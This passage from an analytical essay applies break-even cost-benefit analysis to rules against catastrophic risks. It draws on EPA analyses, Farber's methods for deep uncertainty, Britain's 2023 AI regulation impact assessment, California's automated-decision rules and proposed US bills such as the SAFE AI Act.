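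Farber concludes that the case for making break-even analysis the deciding test remains unproven, though it may well help in some situations. He notes that OMB treated it as one aid among several, and that Sunstein wants to go further. Farber says a proper verdict would require a detailed study of how agencies have used it, which he does not attempt. His stronger point is that people make biased guesses whatever method they use, but comparing a guess with a precise dollar figure can make it look more reliable than it is.

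### How much agencies leave out

Break-even analysis matters because unpriced benefits are common. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examines 45 cost-benefit analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the EPA left out benefits that it had described as important, significant or substantial, or as possibly so, because it didn't have the data to quantify them. Observers usually consider the EPA the best agency at this kind of analysis.

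The omissions can be large. An EPA analysis of arsenic in drinking water did not quantify five of the seven cancers linked to arsenic. The EPA's 2011 analysis of mercury from power plants put a dollar value on only one health effect, the loss of IQ among children whose mothers, while pregnant, had eaten fish caught recreationally in US waters. It excluded harm from fish bought in shops. Sinden also cites a study of 106 analyses by federal agencies, of which only two fully quantified both costs and benefits.

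Assessments give a dollar figure for costs much more often than for benefits. The Regulatory Review cites a study of education rules in which 71% of the assessments did so for costs and 4% for benefits. Comparing only the costs and benefits that have dollar figures is therefore likely to make rules look worse than they are.

The size of the gap also depends on what an agency chooses to price. Sinden describes how the EPA, preparing in 2017 to repeal a rule that protected wetlands, cut its earlier estimate of the rule's benefits by 85% to 90%. The wetlands had not lost value, but the EPA now said it could not price some benefits it had priced earlier, so the rule's costs exceeded its priced benefits. A reader can check such an analysis by calculating how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth to close the gap, and comparing that with the agency's earlier figure.

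Sinden thinks that if agencies almost never have the data for a full cost-benefit analysis, the law should rely more on standards that need less data. Such standards could require the best pollution controls that an industry can feasibly install, or set limits based on what is safe for people's health.

The Regulatory Review article argues that agencies should try harder to produce numbers. It cites a case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission said it could not reliably estimate the cost of a mutual fund rule. A federal appeals court said that uncertainty did not excuse the commission from estimating the economic effects as well as it could, even if that meant hazarding a guess. The article also cites the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who argue that missing figures may lead to too much regulation as well as too little, since an agency can use a vague benefit to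 justify almost anything.

Both sides have a point, but their disagreement is mostly about pollution and similar harms, where better data would help. Nobody can collect data on a catastrophe that has never happened. Sinden's alternatives don't obviously work for such a catastrophe either, because regulators don't know what level of protection would be safe.

### When the required probability is tiny

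If a rule meant to prevent a disaster costs $1 billion a year, the cut in yearly probability needed to break even gets smaller as the loss from the disaster gets larger.

| Loss from the disaster | Cut in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $3,060 trillion (everyone in the United States dies, at $9 million each) | 1 in 3 million |

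A cut of 10 percentage points would prevent one disaster every ten years on average, so after a few decades officials might be able to tell whether the rule was working. A cut of 1 in 1,000 would prevent one every thousand years. For the last row, no one could ever tell from the record whether the rule had achieved its purpose, and experts have no comparable experience to draw on.

Most people also react in much the same way to numbers as small as 1 in 3 million and 1 in 30 million, yet a rule that breaks even at 1 in 3 million would recover only a tenth of its cost at 1 in 30 million. Some officials will round both figures down to zero and reject the rule, while others will assume that any serious effort must achieve 1 in 3 million and approve it.

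The second reaction makes the test too easy to pass. A rule that cost $100 billion a year would need to cut the yearly probability by only about 1 in 30,000. Opposite policies can both pass. One government might ban research on dangerous viruses because a virus could escape from a laboratory, while another expands the same research because it could lead to vaccines. Supporters of each policy can say it surely reduces the risk of a devastating pandemic by some tiny amount, but they can't both be right.

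As with a pause, officials also have to allow for the chance that a rule backfires. If the $1 billion rule has a 60% chance of cutting the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average cut is only 1 in 5 million, too small to justify the cost.

The required cut is the yearly probability without the rule multiplied by the rule's effectiveness, meaning the share of the risk it removes. If the yearly chance of everyone in the United States dying is 1 in 100,000 without the rule, the rule has to remove about 3% of it. At 1 in a million, it has to remove a third, and at 1 in 10 million, even a perfect rule would not repay its cost. Officials can then estimate the probability and the effectiveness separately, and they may have evidence for one of them. For instance, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth,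 and engineers can test parts of a system for deflecting them. For an engineered pandemic, both numbers are largely guesses.

Discounting can change the required cut in probability more than any of this. If the disaster would happen a century from now, a discount rate of 3% a year divides the value of the loss by about 19, and a rate of 7% divides it by more than 800. The required cut rises by the same factor. The 2003 circular suggests that agencies could discount effects on future generations in the usual way and add a separate discussion of what is owed to them. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, reports that economists have since come to favour rates that decline over time, as a hedge in case future people are poorer than expected.

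### Farber's alternatives for catastrophes

Farber's 2022 paper is about what he calls deep uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible outcomes. His examples include runaway AI, climate tipping points and new pandemics. The 2003 circular was in force when he wrote the paper and is in force again, so his criticisms of it apply again. The circular tells agencies facing severe scientific uncertainty to describe a range of plausible scenarios and any information that might help show which is most likely. It doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or how to use them.

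One simple rule for choosing without probabilities, which economists call maxmin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Farber considers it a blunt tool because it can justify enormous spending and is based only on the worst case.

Farber prefers a variant called α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best case. The weight on the worst case, α, reflects how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. Officials have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how much weight to give each. Farber likes the method because it needs only simple arithmetic and puts the value judgments in front of elected officials instead of hiding them in technical work.

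In his example, one model puts the expected harm from a decision at $1 billion, another puts it at $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Suppose a rule costing $4 billion would prevent the harm under either model. Ignoring risk aversion, the two choices are equally good when

10α + 1(1 − α) = 4

The break-even value of α is therefore one-third, so officials should adopt the rule if they give the worse model more weight than that.

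The method helps less with extinction. If the best case is that no harm occurs and the rule would remove the danger completely, the break-even value of α is the rule's cost divided by the loss. For the $1 billion rule, that is 1 in 3 million again. Hardly anyone is optimistic enough to give the worst case so little weight, so the rule passes as soon as officials agree that extinction is plausible enough to consider. The decision then depends on a yes-or-no judgment about plausibility, which is no easier than estimating a tiny probability.

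Considering the best case as well as the worst can weaken the argument for a ban. If a technology's potential gain is as large as its potential loss, banning it is right only for someone who gives the worst case more than half the weight. Considering only the worst case would always favour the ban.

Another approach is to look for policies that perform acceptably in many futures. In Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts run a computer model of a policy under anywhere from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of sets of assumptions. They identify the conditions in which the policy fails, redesign it to cope with them, and run the model again. Officials end up with a policy that works in more futures and a list of the conditions that could still make it fail. Analysts don't have to assign a probability to each future, but they do need a model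 that can represent the catastrophe. Whoever builds that model may overlook the same dangers that Farber accuses agencies of overlooking.

A government could also set a maximum acceptable probability for a particular disaster, like the risk ceiling in Gan's model. This avoids putting a price on the disaster, but someone still has to choose the limit.

Farber doesn't claim any of these methods suits every case. He proposes that OMB adapt the rules agencies already follow when information is missing from an environmental impact statement, and add references to the newer techniques. Agencies would explain which method they chose and why. He also suggests that they share standard scenarios where possible, as climate researchers do. Otherwise two agencies could make different assumptions about the same pandemic, and nobody could tell whether one rule looked better because it was better or because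 its agency had assumed a worse pandemic.

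## Break-even analysis applied to AI regulation

In March 2023, the British government was deciding how to regulate AI. It could give existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, a set of voluntary principles to follow. It could add a legal duty to take account of those principles, along with a central team to monitor risks and coordinate the regulators. Or it could create a new AI regulator with binding rules like those the EU was then drafting. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares each option with doing nothing over ten years. (Some figures differ by £0.1 million because of rounding.)

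| | Cost | Priced benefits | Shortfall | Reduction in AI harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | £203.4m | £35.9m | £167.6m | Low |
| Legal duty and central team (preferred) | £387.0m | £35.9m | £351.1m | Medium |
| Central AI regulator | £7,566.7m | £56.7m | £7,510.1m | High |

The government should have done nothing if only the effects given a monetary value counted, but the only benefits given one were extra profits for AI companies. The department assumed that regulation would raise public trust in AI by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.08 with a central regulator, and that sales would rise as a result. It rated the reduction in harm as low, medium or high and left it out of the totals.

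### What Britain's choice implied

The preferred plan is better than doing nothing if its unpriced benefits are worth at least £351 million, or about 50 pence a year for each person in Britain. It is better than voluntary principles if its unpriced benefits are worth at least £183.5 million more than theirs. It is better than the central regulator unless the regulator's unpriced benefits would be worth at least £7,159 million more, or about £11 a year for each person. These figures are for benefits minus any unpriced costs, such as the loss of the many harmless uses of AI that the department expected the central regulator to block.

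The department worked through one kind of harm as an illustration. A 2018 study put the cost of workplace discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. If AI causes 1% of that and regulation prevents a tenth of AI's share, the benefit is roughly £100 million. The department couldn't say what period the £127 billion covers, because the study was no longer online. If it is a yearly figure, AI's share comes to nearly £11 billion over ten years after discounting. The preferred plan would then break even by preventing about 3% of that share, and the central regulator by preventing about 70%. If the £127 billion covers all ten years, the preferred plan would have to prevent 28% of AI's share, and the regulator would not break even on discrimination alone even if it prevented all of it.

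Clearer rules might also encourage businesses to invest in AI. The department's optimistic forecast of business spending on AI in 2025 was £20 billion higher than its central forecast, and the department suggested that better regulation could close 10% to 20% of the gap. At the 10% profit margin it used elsewhere, closing 2% of such a gap every year would roughly cover the preferred plan's shortfall. But the department gave the preferred plan and the central regulator the same rating for clarity, so this benefit is no reason to choose the regulator.

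The remaining possibility is catastrophe. The assessment lists existential risk from advanced AI among the reasons to act but doesn't estimate how much any option would reduce it. Suppose an AI disaster would cost Britain £1 trillion after discounting, which is less than half of its annual output. The preferred plan would break even if it cut the ten-year probability of that disaster by 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,800. The central regulator would have to cut it by 0.75 points to be better than doing nothing, and by 0.72 points more than the preferred plan to be better than that plan.

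If the preferred plan removed 2% of the risk and the central regulator removed 20%, doing nothing would be best when the ten-year risk was below 1.8%. The preferred plan would be best between 1.8% and 4%, and the regulator above 4%.

There is reason to doubt that the regulator would have removed anything like 20%. The department copied the regulator's rules from the EU's April 2021 draft, which covered things like social scoring and software that marks exams. It noted that the draft predated ChatGPT and wasn't designed for systems like it. The shortlist also didn't include a regulator solely for the most powerful models. The department expected a 300-person regulator to cost the government £385 million over ten years. If a regulator of that size oversaw only a few developers, and they spent another £100 million on compliance, it would break even at a cut of about 0.05 points, a fifteenth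 of the cut the central regulator needed.

The British government planned to start without the legal duty and add it only if monitoring showed a need. According to *AI can be a growth driver* (Hersey, 2025), the government was pursuing a series of small, pro-innovation changes in October 2025, and it was still an open question whether Britain needed a more comprehensive AI law.

### How cost estimates move the results

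Several of the department's cost assumptions carry the note "No evidence to support this estimate". One is that complying with the preferred plan would cost a business 10% as much per AI system as complying with the EU's rules. Another is the share of AI-using businesses that would take any steps to comply, which the department put at 10% under the preferred plan and 40% under the central regulator. The 40% matters most because compliance makes up £6,664 million of the cost of the central regulator option, and in the department's example for 2023, over 90% of the compliance cost falls on businesses that use AI rather than those whose main business is AI.

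The department also tested other shares, from 5% to 20% for the preferred plan and from 20% to 60% for the regulator, and made smaller changes to the share of AI companies affected. The approximate results in the table come from scaling the department's central figures. They include how much each plan would have to reduce the ten-year probability of a £1 trillion disaster to break even.

| Share of businesses that act | Preferred plan: shortfall | Cut needed | Central regulator: shortfall | Cut needed |
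|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £260m | 0.03 points | £4.3bn | 0.4 points |
| Central | £351m | 0.04 points | £7.5bn | 0.75 points |
| High | £520m | 0.05 points | £10.6bn | 1.1 points |

If businesses also had twice as many AI systems as the department assumed, the regulator's highest shortfall would rise to about £20 billion, and it would have to cut the probability by 2 points to break even. Even so, the largest cut the preferred plan might need is far smaller than the smallest the regulator might need. Someone who thinks the preferred plan would cut the probability by 0.1 points can therefore support it without settling the cost estimates, but someone who thinks the central regulator would cut it by 1 point would have to settle them before supporting it.

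American estimates are just as uncertain. California proposed rules that would make businesses tell people when they use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, and let people opt out. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the official estimate that the rules would cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that. The state's economists assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming. They didn't know how many businesses the rules would affect, so they averaged three cases, in which the rules applied to a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law.

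Those costs total $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion over ten years at the 2% discount rate Rinehart uses. The rules break even if notice and the right to opt out are worth $5 to $7 a year to each of California's 39 million people. Rinehart gives a total of $18 billion to $28 billion, about ten times what the official figures add up to. His total would raise the break-even value to about $50 to $70. His total for a related set of rules on risk assessments is also about ten times too high.

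The official estimate may still be too low. It assumes that businesses use their own staff, and Rinehart notes that outside engineers can charge more than four times the official hourly rate. He also asked three chatbots how many hours a business would need in the first year. Claude and Grok gave between 450 and 730, and ChatGPT gave between 80 and 300. These answers are weak evidence because nobody compared them with the hours any business had spent. Agency estimates can be too low or too high. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

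Rules that cover only a few developers cost far less. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Industry groups said that estimate was much too low. But even at $815,500 a company, the highest figure Rinehart cites, 15 companies would spend about $12 million a year. The rule would break even if the reports helped officials cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by about 1 in 80,000.

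### Caution and flexibility

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI rules because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. They consider break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that officials should guard against grave harm before they have proof of it. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, but treat a rule as an investment that they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. That requires them to monitor how well the rule works and be willing to reopen the decision. They also see lessons in environmental regulation, including a standard measure of regulatory risk.

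Caution can conflict with flexibility, because it favours adopting a rule early when flexibility may favour waiting. Break-even analysis can show how much caution a decision requires. In the British example, the central regulator had to cut the probability of a £1 trillion disaster by 0.72 percentage points more than the preferred plan to break even. Officials who weigh a disaster twice as heavily as an equal cost would need a cut of only 0.36 points. If they expected a cut of only 0.1 points, they would have to weigh the disaster about seven times as heavily to choose the regulator. According to Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, other interest groups promote an "innovation principle" instead of a precautionary one. Someone who gives lost innovation extra weight would need a larger cut in the probability of disaster to choose the regulator.

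Flexibility can also cost money. The preferred plan costs £183.5 million more than voluntary principles, partly because it pays for a central team to monitor risks. Suppose the team could find that the central regulator's unpriced benefits would be £12 billion greater than the preferred plan's. Switching to the regulator would then bring a net gain of £4.8 billion. If the government would not otherwise have learned this, a 4% chance of learning it in time is enough to justify the extra £183.5 million.

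### The SAFE AI Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on the most advanced AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

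The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

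Suppose that the testing and evaluators this bill requires cost $1 billion a year, and that the yearly benefits of AI to Americans grow by $120 billion each year. If testing kept the country one month behind where it would otherwise be, Americans would lose $10 billion a year. If a limit on capabilities raised the lag to six months, they would lose $60 billion a year. These costs are all assumptions for illustration. The table shows how much the law would have to cut the yearly probability of a disaster to break even, for one disaster that costs $1 trillion and one that kills a tenth of Americans. At $9 million a life, the second would cost $306 trillion.

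| Costs counted | Total a year | Cut needed for a $1 trillion disaster | Cut needed if a tenth of Americans would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluators | $1 billion | 0.1 points | 1 in 306,000 |
| Also a one-month lag | $11 billion | 1.1 points | 1 in 28,000 |
| Also a six-month lag instead of one month | $61 billion | 6.1 points | 1 in 5,000 |

Counting only the cost of testing and evaluators would make the break-even point 11 times too low if the law caused a one-month lag, and 61 times too low if it caused a six-month lag. With a six-month lag, the law would have to prevent a $1 trillion disaster about once every 16 years to break even.

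The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts put the chance of a worldwide disaster on that scale by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, or about 0.04% and 0.2% a year. If Americans died in the same proportion as everyone else, a law with a one-month lag would have to remove about 9% of the risk to break even if progress is slow, or 2% if it is rapid. Lengthening the lag to six months would cost another $50 billion a year, so the limit on capabilities would have to remove a further 39% or 8% of the risk. The forecasts don't assume that Congress does nothing, so the risk without a law may be higher and the required reductions smaller.

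The limit is therefore much easier to justify if progress is rapid, and CAISI would not have to impose it unless that happened. Suppose officials think slow and rapid progress are equally likely and expect the limit to remove 20% of the risk. Imposing it would gain $77.5 billion a year if progress is rapid and lose $24.5 billion if it is slow. Without better information, they should impose it, because the average gain is $26.5 billion. If evaluators inside the companies could tell officials whether progress was rapid or slow, officials could avoid the loss when it was slow, and the average gain would rise to about $39 billion. The information would be worth about $12 billion a year, which is more than the combined cost of testing, the evaluators and a one-month lag.

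Hashim and colleagues think the draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Suppose half of the danger over the next ten years falls in those 18 months. Starting late would save 15% of the law's ten-year cost but lose half its benefit, so to break even the law would have to remove 1.7 times as large a share of the remaining risk as it would if it started immediately. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, most measures would start around the end of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not by then. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting AI development would start almost immediately and could reduce the danger in the meantime.

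### Competition and development elsewhere

Official cost estimates often cover only compliance. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the British assessment, notes that the EU's supporting study for its AI Act calculated only total compliance costs. Frontier Economics also examined effects on small businesses, prices, trust and market uncertainty, and the effect of banning some systems. It estimated that changing the rules of existing regulators would reduce AI revenue in Britain less than creating a central regulator would.

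Rules can weaken competition when compliance costs every developer about the same amount. A requirement that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. If smaller companies left the market and prices rose by 1% in a $100 billion market, customers would pay up to $1 billion more a year. Most of that would be a transfer from customers to the remaining companies. Society would lose the benefits of purchases that customers no longer make and of products that the smaller companies would have developed.

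Congress can reduce this problem by making the rules lighter for smaller developers. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, did this by tying requirements to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small developer with a dangerous model would then face fewer checks, so the law might also remove less of the risk.

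A law may also push development to countries with weaker rules. Suppose it makes development in the United States 10% less risky, but work that moves abroad becomes twice as risky as it was before the law. If a tenth of all development moved, total risk would rise by 1%. The law reduces total risk only if less than about 9% of development moves, and the share must be much smaller than that for the law to justify its cost. If 5% moved, the law would remove only 4.5% of the risk instead of 10%, so its break-even probability would be more than twice as high.
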